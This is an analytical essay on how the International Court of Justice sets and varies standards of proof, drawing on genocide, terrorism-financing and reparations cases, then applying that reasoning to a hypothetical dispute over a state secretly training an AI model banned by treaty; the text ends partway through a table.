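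The main objection is that innocent governments also keep secrets. Minutes of a defence council may reveal weapons stocks, informants or plans for a future war, and the state asking for them may be the enemy in that war. If every refusal counted against the state that made it, a hostile state could bring a weak case, demand its opponent's most sensitive documents, and force that opponent to choose between protecting its security and winning the lawsuit. Some states might also withdraw their consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

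How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. In an invented example, the judges think a state is 70 per cent likely to be guilty, and a guilty state would refuse to produce a certain document nine times out of ten.

| How often an innocent state would refuse | Likelihood of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 10% | 95% |

If guilty and innocent states refuse to produce evidence equally often, a refusal is not evidence either way. The Court treated Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders in roughly this way. The last row describes a case like a missing custody record for a prisoner who died, which an innocent police force would be eager to produce.

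How much a refusal reveals depends partly on what the judges request. Almost any state would refuse to hand over all its military archives. An innocent state has much less reason to withhold the minutes of one meeting if unrelated passages are removed and only the judges read the rest, so refusing that request is stronger evidence against a state. The Yugoslav tribunal took this approach in the *Blaškić* case in 1997, when its appeal judges held that states could not withhold documents simply by invoking national security, but that a single judge could examine sensitive ones in private.

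The ICJ would have to develop a procedure for judges to see papers that one party cannot. It can already close hearings to the public, as it did for witnesses in the case against Myanmar, but the opposing state remains in the room. The new procedure would be a serious departure from the equality of the parties. It may be acceptable if the judges use the papers only to check whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, and not as proof of guilt that one party cannot contest.

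Reversing the burden of proof is much harder to defend for the gravest charges. The Court must be fully convinced before it finds that a state committed genocide. If the burden were reversed, it could make that finding while still undecided, because the state had failed to disprove the charge. An adverse inference avoids this contradiction because the judges treat the state's refusal to produce evidence as one piece of evidence among others and must still be fully convinced. The inference would seldom decide such a case by itself, but it could weaken an innocent explanation that the state has asserted and refuses to document.

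States can also agree on the consequences of a refusal before any dispute arises. If a treaty gives inspectors a right of access, shutting them out is itself a breach. A treaty banning some kinds of AI development, for example, could give inspectors a right to enter data centres. The applicant would then have to prove only that the inspectors were refused entry, and they could testify to that before the Court.

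## How the required level varies, and whether it should

What an applicant has to prove depends partly on the obligation it relies on, as the example of the data centre inspectors shows. The Court also requires less certainty at some stages of a case than at others. Farnelli notes that scholars have tried to predict how strict the Court will be from factors such as the stage of the proceedings, the subject of the dispute and the legal rule the applicant relies on.

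### Interim orders

The Court requires the least proof when a state requests provisional measures to protect its rights while the case continues. Since 2009 it has required that those rights be "at least plausible". The state must also show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

Myanmar tried to raise this threshold at the hearings in December 2019. It argued that such a grave accusation needed evidence of genocidal intent from the start, and that the facts had other possible explanations. The ICJ replied in its order of January 2020 that the exceptional gravity of the allegations was not a decisive reason to determine intent at that stage. A resolution of the UN General Assembly and the reports of the Fact-Finding Mission were enough to make it plausible that the Rohingya had rights that needed protection.

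The Court had been stricter in April 2017, when Ukraine asked it to stop money and weapons from crossing the Russian border to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine relied on the Terrorism Financing Convention, which covers people who provide funds intending or knowing that someone will use them for terrorism. The Court refused the request because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence to make that intention or knowledge plausible. This order is hard to reconcile with the one in The Gambia's case against Myanmar. The best explanation may be that the Mission had already reported signs of genocidal intent in Myanmar, so The Gambia had evidence of intent even though the Court did not require it.

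People often mistake such orders for verdicts. Bills notes that the press reported the Court's first order in South Africa's case against Israel, in January 2024, as a "ruling" on genocidal acts. Joan Donoghue, the Court's President at the time, later told the BBC that the judges had found it plausible that Palestinians had a right to protection from genocide, but had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible.

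A low threshold is easy to defend when an order would place little burden on an innocent state. Myanmar had no legitimate interest in committing genocide or destroying evidence, so an order forbidding both would have barely restricted it even if every allegation had been false. The order also had its own legal effects. IIMM reports that the Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had violated the requirement to preserve evidence.

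Other interim orders are much more demanding, such as the Court's March 2022 order that Russia suspend its military operations in Ukraine. If a court wrongly gave such an order to a country defending itself, people might die. It would make sense to require stronger evidence for an order to stop fighting than for an order to keep documents, but the plausibility test does not openly distinguish between them.

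### A serious risk of genocide

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and the Court expects more of a state with influence over the likely killers. A state can meet this duty even if it fails to stop the killing, provided that it tried.

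Serbia was held responsible for failing to prevent the genocide but not for complicity in it, because the two required different levels of knowledge. Complicity required knowledge of the killers' intent, while for prevention it was enough that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger once Bosnian Serb forces had taken Srebrenica. The Court observed that the Yugoslav state had been "in a position of influence" over the Bosnian Serbs (UN News, 2007).

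The standard of proof for the claim about prevention was still high. A court can demand near certainty that a risk existed, even when the harm itself was uncertain. If an intelligence service tells its government that there is a 30 per cent chance of a massacre, the government cannot be sure that the massacre will happen, but judges who later read the warning can be almost certain that the government knew of the risk.

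In 2007 the Court took away much of this advantage by holding that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide had taken place. An applicant suing another state for inaction therefore also had to prove, by "fully conclusive" evidence, that the killers had genocidal intent.

The International Court of Justice returned to the duty to prevent genocide in paragraphs 471 to 488 of its 2026 judgment. According to Pavlopoulos's *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026), the Court recognised that a state may breach this duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. Milanovic, in the first part of the EJIL: Talk! analysis, considers the ruling on this duty the judgment's one clear departure from earlier case law. If a serious risk is now enough, an applicant could win without proving that anyone committed genocide, and could sue while there was still time to prevent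 it.

The change had little effect on the result against Myanmar, because the majority found that genocide had occurred. It could matter much more in a case against a state that supplies or shelters the likely perpetrators. The judges would have to decide what makes a risk "serious", and a low threshold would expose many governments to claims over atrocities that never happened.

### The duty to investigate in Ukraine v. Russia

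The Court ruled on Ukraine's case about terrorism financing on 31 January 2024. The Convention obliges states to act against people who finance terrorism, with separate duties to freeze their funds, investigate them, prosecute or extradite them, and help other countries' investigators. It does not forbid states to finance terrorism themselves. The Court also read "funds" narrowly, excluding weapons and training. This removed much of Ukraine's case, including the part about the missile system that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

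For what remained, the Court asked how much information each duty required before a state had to act.

| Duty | What Russia needed to have before it had to act | Did Russia breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze funds | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the funds were for financing terrorism | No |
| Investigate | Information that an alleged offender might be on its territory | Yes |
| Prosecute or extradite | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone had committed the offence | No |
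| Assist Ukraine's investigations | Requests with enough detail about the alleged offence | No |

The threshold for investigating is lower because the Convention's duty applies when a person "is alleged to have committed" an offence, before anyone has proved it. The Court reasoned that a state investigates to find out whether a crime took place, and that some details will be missing at the start. It did not, however, require states to investigate wholly unsubstantiated allegations.

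Ukraine had sent diplomatic notes that named suspects and described how they raised and moved money. Russia answered months later that some of these people did not exist in Russia or that it could not locate them. The Court held, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had failed in its duty to investigate, although Ukraine had not proved that anyone had financed terrorism.

The Court declared that Russia had breached the Convention and still had to investigate sufficiently substantiated allegations, but it awarded Ukraine no compensation. Part of the reason to require less proof that a state ignored a warning is that this finding will usually have milder consequences than a finding that the warning was true.

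Other treaties also specify what triggers a duty. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, requires a prompt investigation wherever there is "reasonable ground to believe" that torture has taken place. Treaty drafters can therefore make some violations easier to prove, without changing the Court's standard of proof, by adding duties to investigate or report and rights of inspection.

### Compensation for the war in the Congo

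In February 2022 the Court decided how much Uganda owed the Congo for the unlawful acts it had found in 2005. The Congo asked for more than $11 billion. Most of its evidence was too weak to support exact figures, which is unsurprising after a war in which many people died in remote places and many records disappeared.

The Court held that proving responsibility requires a higher standard than proving the extent of the damage. If the evidence leaves no doubt that the unlawful act caused a real injury but does not show how large the injury was, the Court may exceptionally award a "global sum" that is "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence" and takes fairness into account. The Court awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources.

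The Court awarded $325 million in total, about 3 per cent of the claim, so the relaxed standard of proof did not lead to a generous award. The Congo attributed 180,000 civilian deaths to Uganda, but the Court estimated between 10,000 and 15,000. The money for harm to people covered deaths, injuries, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of hundreds of thousands of people. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 for each. The Court did not show how it had divided this sum, which makes the figure difficult to criticise or defend.

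The Congo also claimed for damage to its whole economy, but the Court awarded nothing for this because the Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link between that damage and Uganda's conduct.

A flexible standard of proof makes more sense for the amount of compensation than for responsibility, because a court must decide whether or not a state broke the law, but it can adjust a sum of money to the evidence. An award that is 20 per cent too high does limited harm. Awarding nothing because nobody could count the dead would let Uganda benefit from the chaos of the war, even though the Court had already found that its forces acted unlawfully.

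### Why graver charges might need stronger proof

The level of proof required can vary with the stage of a case and the obligation at stake. It is more controversial whether the Court should also require stronger proof for graver accusations. In *Oil Platforms*, Judge Higgins noted broad agreement that judges need more confidence in the evidence when the charge is graver. This could mean that judges should examine the evidence for a grave charge more carefully, or that they should be more certain before accepting the charge. The Court took the second approach in the genocide cases.

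English judges have expressed similar ideas. Farnelli quotes Lord Denning, who wrote in a 1950 divorce case that neither criminal nor civil cases have an absolute standard. The degree of proof, he said, depends on "the mind of the reasonable and just man" considering the subject. Denning thought a civil court would require more proof of fraud than of negligence.

One reason to require stronger proof is the harm that a wrong finding would cause to a government's reputation and finances, and to its citizens, including those who opposed the government. The state can ask the Court to revise the judgment only on the basis of a newly discovered, decisive fact, and only within ten years of the judgment. But the same limits apply to an applicant that wrongly loses, so they favour neither side.

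Another argument rests on respect for states, which may withdraw their consent to the Court's jurisdiction if it condemns them on evidence they consider thin. Bills concludes that the Court's approach to proof depends mainly on its sensitivity to the interests and preferences of the states before it. The Court is more restrained when the stakes for those states are high and more pragmatic when less sensitive interests are involved. This sensitivity may explain the Court's practice better than it justifies it. The applicant is also a state, and in a genocide case many of the people with most at stake are not represented by any government.

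Some lawyers also argue that grave wrongs are rare, so judges should require more evidence before believing that one occurred. In a 1996 child-protection case, Lord Nicholls wrote that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and so the stronger the evidence must be. He kept the standard itself at the balance of probabilities.

### Why gravity might not justify a higher standard

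Nicholls was right to keep rarity separate from the standard. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state committed a common violation and a 2 per cent chance that it committed a very rare one. In each case the judge then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely to exist if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. (All the figures are invented.)

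| Type of violation | Probability before the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20% | 96% |
| Rare | 2% | 67% |

The same evidence leaves much more doubt about the rare violation, so the applicant would already need stronger evidence to reach 96 per cent. A judge who also raised the standard because such violations are rare would count their rarity twice.

It is also easy to exaggerate how rare a wrong is in the circumstances. Lord Hoffmann observed that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was a dog. Baroness Hale replied in a 2008 case that this changes if someone saw the animal near London Zoo's lion enclosure when the door was open. Similarly, although genocide is rare among all the things that governments do, it is less rare among governments whose soldiers have just burned hundreds of villages belonging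 to one minority.

Another objection is that the Court does not punish anyone. It wrote in 2007 that a state's responsibility for genocide is not criminal. A finding of genocide harms a state's reputation, but so does a finding that the state waged an aggressive war or looted a neighbour.

A high standard can also make some kinds of claim almost impossible to prove. In *Pulp Mills*, Judge Christopher Greenwood argued for the balance of probabilities in environmental disputes between states for this reason. The argument is even stronger for grave wrongs that governments try to hide. But difficulty of proof alone does not justify a lower standard, because false accusations may also have little evidence behind them.

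In an opinion in the 2026 case, Judge Hilary Charlesworth, one of the nine judges who held Myanmar responsible, invited the Court to reconsider its insistence on fully conclusive evidence of genocide. The majority declined. Milanovic disagrees with Charlesworth about which crimes the strict standard covers, arguing in the second part of the EJIL: Talk! analysis that the Court has never confined it to genocide and that its case law would require the same proof of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

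*Armed Activities* is hard to reconcile with that view, because the Court did not require fully conclusive evidence before finding that Ugandan troops had killed and tortured civilians. If Milanovic is nevertheless right, the strict standard would apply to most of the worst accusations that arise from wars, and Charlesworth's proposal would matter well beyond genocide.

### Weighing the two possible errors

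Much of this dispute is about whether it is worse for the Court to find a breach that never happened or to miss one that did. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a simple way to relate the standard of proof to how serious each error is. The American law professor John Kaplan applied it to criminal trials in 1968.

Let F be the harm from finding against an innocent state, and M the harm from missing a real breach. Assume a correct decision does no harm. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the breach happened.

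If the Court finds a breach, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it finds none, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × M. Finding a breach is the better choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M.

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

**p > F / (F + M)**

Only the ratio between the costs matters, so the units can be anything.

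| Cost of a false finding (F) | Cost of a missed breach (M) | Find a breach if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

In the first row, suppose the judges put the probability of a breach at 0.85. The expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 if they find a breach and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if they don't, so they should not find a breach. At a probability of 0.95, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so they should find one. If the two errors are equally bad, the required level is the balance of probabilities. In the last row, the judges should act on an allegation that is probably false, because missing a real breach would be four times as bad as a false alarm.

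That last result is reasonable for provisional measures, though it would be alarming as a standard for condemning a state. An unnecessary order to preserve documents does little damage, while failing to make a necessary one may ruin the case. The duty to investigate similarly has a low threshold because checking a false tip wastes some police time, while ignoring a true one may allow an attack to be funded.

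Under this rule, the argument from gravity is also incomplete. A false finding of genocide is much worse than a false finding about a customs post, but failing to find a genocide that occurred is also much worse than missing a breach over a customs post. Gravity justifies a higher standard only if it increases the harm of a false finding (F) by a larger proportion than the harm of a missed breach (M). If F rises from 2 to 20 and M from 1 to 10, the threshold stays at two thirds. If F rises to 90 instead, with the same rise in M, the threshold becomes 0.9.

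Defenders of the Court's standard therefore need to do more than show that a charge of genocide is terrible for the accused. A judge who insists on 95 per cent certainty is treating a false finding of a breach as 19 times as bad as a failure to find a real one. That might be right when a prison sentence is at stake, because most people think it much worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. It is harder to defend when the accused is a state, because a missed breach may leave a threatened people without protection or compensation.

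### What the calculation leaves out

Judges do not state probabilities, and it is unclear whether they could. The Court said it was "fully convinced" of Myanmar's intent, but nobody knows whether nine judges would have put the same percentage on that. There is also no record of hundreds of similar cases to check such a figure against. A threshold of 90 per cent would look more exact than it was, since one judge might call the evidence against a state 88 per cent convincing and another might call the same evidence 92 per cent convincing.

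The harm done by each kind of error is even harder to agree on. An accused government will stress the damage to its reputation, and survivors will stress the harm of not being believed. Missing a real breach does more harm if the public takes "not proved" to mean "innocent". After Bosnia failed to prove its main claim in 2007, UN News reported that the Court had "overwhelmingly acquitted" Serbia of committing genocide.

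F and M also describe a single decision, but a standard of proof affects what states do afterwards. A low standard may encourage governments to bring weak cases against their enemies, and a high one may encourage them to destroy evidence. These effects could outweigh the harm from an error in any one case, and they are very hard to measure.

Finally, in practice, a judge who thinks genocide is likely but not certain enough may still hold that the state breached another duty, such as the duty to punish, as some of the dissenters did in the case against Myanmar. The rule, however, is based on the assumption that the Court can only find the breach or reject the claim.

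## What proof of a secret AI project would look like

Suppose a treaty bans the training of AI models above a certain size and gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about the ban. One party then accuses another of training such a model in secret. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a specialist staff. All of these leave traces, though there would be no mass graves or survivors to testify.

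No such treaty existed in early December 2026. In September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). That same week, Miotti urged governments to go further and ban it (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In November, Martin and Kelly were still proposing a system of verifiable limits (*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, 2026).

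The closest thing to a treaty text is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. States would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. The example below uses these limits.

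### The evidence and its innocent explanations

Published figures on how well satellite images, electricity data and chip sales reveal data centres come mainly from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). No one appears to have measured how often whistleblowers, intercepted messages or staff movements lead to detection.

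| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanations | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | A building with unusually heavy cooling that runs day and night | A commercial data centre, a cryptocurrency mine, a factory | One program found every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and none of the four below |
| Power use | A large load that hardly varies | Cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines, continuous industrial processes | No detection rate for hidden data centres; 6 of 796 large buildings in one sample had a similarly flat load |
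| Chip purchases and diversions | Someone in the country obtained enough chips | Resale, rental, stockpiling, ordinary cloud services | Researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner; no rate for smuggled chips |
| Staff movements | Specialists have gone to work on something they do not discuss | Commercial secrecy, permitted military work | None found |
| Whistleblowers | What the computers were for and who gave the orders | A grudge, a reward, a misunderstanding | None found |
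| Intercepted messages | What officials knew and intended | Boasting, ambiguous code words, forgery | None found |
| Refused inspections | The state is hiding something, though not what | Military or trade secrets | Not applicable |

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat. It fits in a building of some 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

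The 10 MW figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. A state might build underground, and Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that some detection methods may not distinguish a data centre there from other construction. It might also build on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes the feasibility of this on the necessary scale as unclear.

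Thermal images show whether a site is running, but many things give off heat. SatVu, which takes such images from space at a resolution of 3.5 metres, told DataCentreNews UK that it also plans to monitor steel and cement plants.

Electricity use can expose much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A typical business closes at night, so its average load is about half its peak, whereas a training site runs around the clock. Utilities already find similar hidden loads. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

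These methods are much less effective against a foreign government. The utility in British Columbia was searching its own grid, while a state accused of cheating controls the meters and can refuse to share the data. It could also put the chips behind the meter of a much larger user, such as a refinery, or generate the power separately. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Elon Musk's xAI began powering a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the border in Mississippi. A naval reactor would be harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

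Chip sales are easier to follow because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A fiftieth of those would fill a data centre with 20,000 chips. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, comes with a modelled estimate of how much computing power a state could divert. According to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the estimate is that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

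A secret project may not need a large hidden site. Rahman calculates that two groups of 16 H100s, connected by an ordinary internet line, could exceed 10²⁴ operations within two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million, and neither group would be big enough to require registration. Rahman adds that an inspector who found one group might be unable to prove it was part of a larger run.

People can explain what the machines were for, which is why Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help enforce their draft. People working on a secret project may be afraid of what they are building. States could also reward whistleblowers, though this might look like paying citizens to betray their country, and it gives witnesses a reason to exaggerate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking financial records for hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers,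 and offering them jobs on a fake project as a sting. A successful sting would prove that someone was willing to break the ban, but it would not prove that a real project existed.

### An invented case

Suppose states A and B have joined the treaty. Satellite images show a new hall beside a dam in northern B, with cooling towers far too big for an ordinary building of its size. B has registered no computers there and tells A that the hall is a cold store. After A publishes the images, B's energy minister says a private company rents out computing power there and should have registered. B refuses to let inspectors in, citing the confidentiality of the company's customers. A sues B for secretly training a banned model.

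The table lists A's evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest under the approach in *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities*.

| A's evidence | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The minister's statement that the hall contains computers | A senior official concedes something that hurts B | It concedes nothing about training |
| The grid company's log, which records a steady 32 MW for a year | Engineers kept it at the time for ordinary business reasons | A hacked the company to get it, and has only a copy |
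| Images from two commercial satellite companies | Neither company has a stake in the case | The judges need experts to interpret them |
| A technician who has left B | She installed the chips herself and can face cross-examination | She heard only from a colleague that the hall was training a banned model, and she hopes for a reward |
| Another country's customs records of 20,000 chips sold to a trading firm in B | They are official and date from the time of the sale | They do not show where the firm sent the chips |
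| Newspaper reports about the hall | They agree with one another | A's own officials may have briefed every reporter |

The Court might admit the log even though it was obtained by hacking. In *Corfu Channel*, it used as evidence mines that Britain had recovered in an illegal sweep, though it never explained why it could.

*Corfu Channel* would also let A rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because B controls the territory and keeps inspectors out. But B's control of the province would not prove that its government knew what was happening in the hall, and A's inferences would still have to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

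The Court inferred that Albania knew about the minefield partly from what its look-outs must have seen. Similarly, B's grid company could hardly overlook a customer that uses as much electricity as 26,000 American homes. But engineers who see a steady 32 MW load know only that they have a big customer, whereas soldiers who see ships laying mines can tell that the channel has become dangerous. B's false answer about the cold store would count against it, much as Albania's silence about the minefield did, but it would count for less if it came from a local official who had never visited the site.

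*Oil Platforms* shows where A's case has a gap. Suppose the technician brought out a chip whose serial number matches the batch in the customs records. This link is stronger than the American one because the chip came from the hall itself, while the American evidence was found nearby. At least part of the shipment probably reached the hall. But the serial number does not show what the chip was computing. On that point A has only second-hand testimony, which the Court has discounted since Kovacic's evidence about the Yugoslav ships.

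### Is commercial computing a reasonable explanation?

Heavy cooling, thousands of chips and a steady supply of power are consistent with a commercial data centre as well as a secret AI project. The company could have served paying customers and trained a banned model on the same machines, so proof of real customers would not clear State B. But State A would still need evidence that the banned training took place.

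A could weaken B's explanation by asking what other evidence a real business would produce. A company that rents out 20,000 chips should have contracts, invoices and a lot of data passing between the hall and its customers. If B cannot identify any customers, even to the judges in private, its explanation becomes much less believable.

B's secrecy is weaker evidence than it seems, because B might be hiding something else. The trading firm may have bought the chips in violation of another country's export controls, or the company may be evading tax. The military might be using the hall for permitted work, such as simulating weapons. Any of these explanations could defeat A's claim, even if B had to admit to some other wrong, as Serbia did when it argued that it had expelled people but not tried to destroy them.

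How strongly a running data centre suggests a breach also depends on the treaty's wording. The blogger David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools for checking what a data centre is computing are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably require data centres to shut down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. B could hardly explain a running data centre as ordinary business under such a treaty, but the explanation would be much stronger under one that permits data centres and limits only what they train.

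### The site, the training and the government

State A has to prove that the site exists, that someone used it to train a banned model, and that State B's government knew. The evidence is strongest for the site's existence, which the minister has admitted. If the treaty requires registration, the site's existence alone proves a breach, though a much less serious one than State A alleges.

The training is much harder to prove. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s running constantly could complete 10²⁷ operations in two years. At that rate they would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴, a thousandth of the total, in less than 18 hours. The company could therefore do only legitimate commercial work for 364 days of the year and break the treaty on the remaining day, and its satellite images and power records for the year would look almost the same as if it had complied.

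*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that detailed power measurements could distinguish developing an AI model from running a finished one. But they would not show whether the hall trained one banned model or a series of small permitted ones. The best evidence would be the training records or the model itself, which are probably inside the hall.

The evidence A would need to prove that the government knew about the project depends on who ran it. If a ministry ran it, proof of the project would largely prove knowledge as well. If a private company ran it, A would need evidence connecting officials to the training, such as a message, an order or a payment. The grid company's records would show only that officials could have found out about the hall.

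Certainty about the site can easily make the whole charge look stronger than it is. Suppose the judges think it 98 per cent likely that the site is a data centre, 60 per cent likely that such a site trained a banned model, and 80 per cent likely that the government knew if it did. The chance that all three are true is only about 47 per cent. (These figures, like those in the next two calculations, are invented.)

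### How the clues combine

Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of the combined case. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Say that before seeing any of the evidence, the judges put the probability that B secretly trained a banned model at 5 per cent. The odds are 5/95, or 1 to 19. Each clue multiplies the odds by the number of times likelier that clue is if the charge is true than if it is false. For three independent clues with factors of 8, 5 and 3:

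(5/95) × 8 × 5 × 3 ≈ 6.3

Odds of 6.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.3/7.3, or about 86 per cent.

Now suppose the clues overlap. A's analysts assumed the chips went to the hall because they already knew how much power it used, and the technician had read about the hall in a newspaper before she spoke to A. The chips and the testimony then add less to what the judges already know, and their factors fall to 2 and 1.5.

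| Clue | Factor if independent | Probability after this clue | Factor with overlap | Probability after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power records | 8 | 30% | 8 | 30% |
| Chip purchases | 5 | 68% | 2 | 46% |
| Technician's testimony | 3 | 86% | 1.5 | 56% |

Both columns list the same evidence, but the overlap lowers the probability by 30 percentage points. This drop illustrates the Court's warning in *Nicaragua* about many newspaper reports that come from one source. The calculation also supports Judge Buergenthal's complaint in *Oil Platforms* about examining evidence piece by piece, since none of these clues alone would raise the probability above 30 per cent.

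The result also depends on the probability the judge starts with, as it did for common and rare violations. Even with three independent clues, a judge who started at 1 per cent instead of 5 would end at only about 55 per cent.

The size of each factor depends on which innocent explanation the judges have in mind. Only 6 of the 796 large buildings in the sample had a flat power load. Assuming that nine in ten data centres have one, a flat load is more than 100 times more likely in a data centre than in other large buildings. But B already admits that the hall is a data centre. If the innocent explanation is that it is an honest one, a factor of 8 for the power records would be far too high, because an honest data centre would probably have a flat load too.

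A high detection rate does not by itself make a detection strong evidence of a prohibited project. A program that detected every data centre above 10 MW would detect permitted and prohibited ones equally well.

A detection rate is more useful when a search finds nothing. If A had searched all of B by satellite and seen no large data centre, that would be good evidence that B had no unconcealed site above 10 MW. It would be almost no evidence about small sites, since the program missed all of those. The Court reasoned similarly about the arms traffic in *Nicaragua*, where it thought American surveillance would have detected heavy shipments but perhaps not light ones.

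### Intelligence that a state cannot disclose

Suppose A has also intercepted a call in which an official in B's defence ministry discusses the training. This might be the only evidence linking the government to the project. But if A plays the recording in court, B will learn which line A is listening to and stop using it.

This problem would be common under a treaty like the draft because, as Scher and colleagues explain, the monitoring body would rely mainly on the parties for important intelligence. A could summarise the call without releasing the recording, but the judges could not test the summary. They would not know whether the official was boasting or whether A had left out a later call in which the official said the plan had been cancelled. Even an honest government can misread intelligence. In 2003 the United States presented intercepted conversations and satellite images to the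 UN Security Council as evidence of hidden Iraqi weapons, but inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

A could instead use the call as a lead. If the call reveals where the hall is, A can buy commercial satellite images of the site, look for permits, suppliers and former employees, and then build its case without mentioning the call. The research group Epoch AI already identifies large data centres this way. Its *Methodology* describes using news, satellite images, permits and company disclosures, most of them public. This approach works well for proving that the site exists but less well for proving what officials knew, which satellite images rarely show.

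A could also share the intelligence with the treaty's inspectors in confidence and ask them to visit the hall. The judges would then hear from inspectors who had seen the evidence, or who could testify that B had kept them out. A would need the intelligence only to persuade the inspectors that a visit was worthwhile, not to prove anything in court.

If the judges read the secret file and B cannot, they might rely on a mistake that B, the party most likely to spot it, could easily have corrected. For example, the official on the recording may share a name with someone else, or "the big run" may refer to a weather forecast.

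### Forged digital evidence

Power logs, messages and recordings are easy to copy and alter. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. The problem predates AI. In a territorial and maritime dispute that the Court decided in 2001, Bahrain challenged the authenticity of 82 documents that Qatar had filed, and Qatar announced that it would no longer rely on them.

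The risk of forgery limits how much even the most damning document can prove. Suppose A produces an order from B's defence minister to train the banned model. If B is guilty, the chance that such an order would exist and reach A is 40 per cent. If B is innocent, the chance that somebody would forge one is 4 per cent. The order is therefore ten times more likely if B is guilty, and it raises a 5 per cent prior probability of guilt to about 34 per cent. If forgery became easier and the 4 per cent rose to 20 per cent, the same order would raise the probability of guilt only to about 10 per cent. More explicit wording would not help, because a forger can write that too.

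Evidence is more useful to judges when they can check it against something physical. If the grid company's log records 32 MW on a night when a thermal image shows a cold building, either the log is wrong or the power went somewhere else. A forger who knew about the image could have made the log match, so the test works best with images that were not public when A obtained the log. It also matters who has handled a file, because a copy that an independent body received and dated before the dispute began is much harder to fake than one that A produced after filing its case. The Court could have its own experts examine the files under Article 50 of its Statute, but they would need the originals as well as printed extracts.

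Because logs can be forged, a guilty B can also easily claim that a genuine log is fake. The judges can then ask for the grid company's original. An innocent B would usually want to produce it, because one authentic record could discredit A's whole case, so a refusal would count heavily against B. B might instead produce a forged log, and the experts would then have to compare both versions with the thermal images and records from the dam.

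## Which threshold would suit allegations of secret AI development

In the invented case of the hall beside the dam, the judges were almost certain that State B had an undeclared data centre, but much less sure what it was for. Whether State A wins depends on the standard of proof and on what the treaty makes unlawful. The table applies three standards to the same probabilities. (The percentages for the standards are only illustrations, since courts do not define them in numbers.)

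| What A has to prove | Probability | Balance of probabilities (above 50%) | Clear and convincing (say, 75%) | Fully conclusive (say, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B had a data centre that it failed to declare | 98% | Proved | Proved | Proved |
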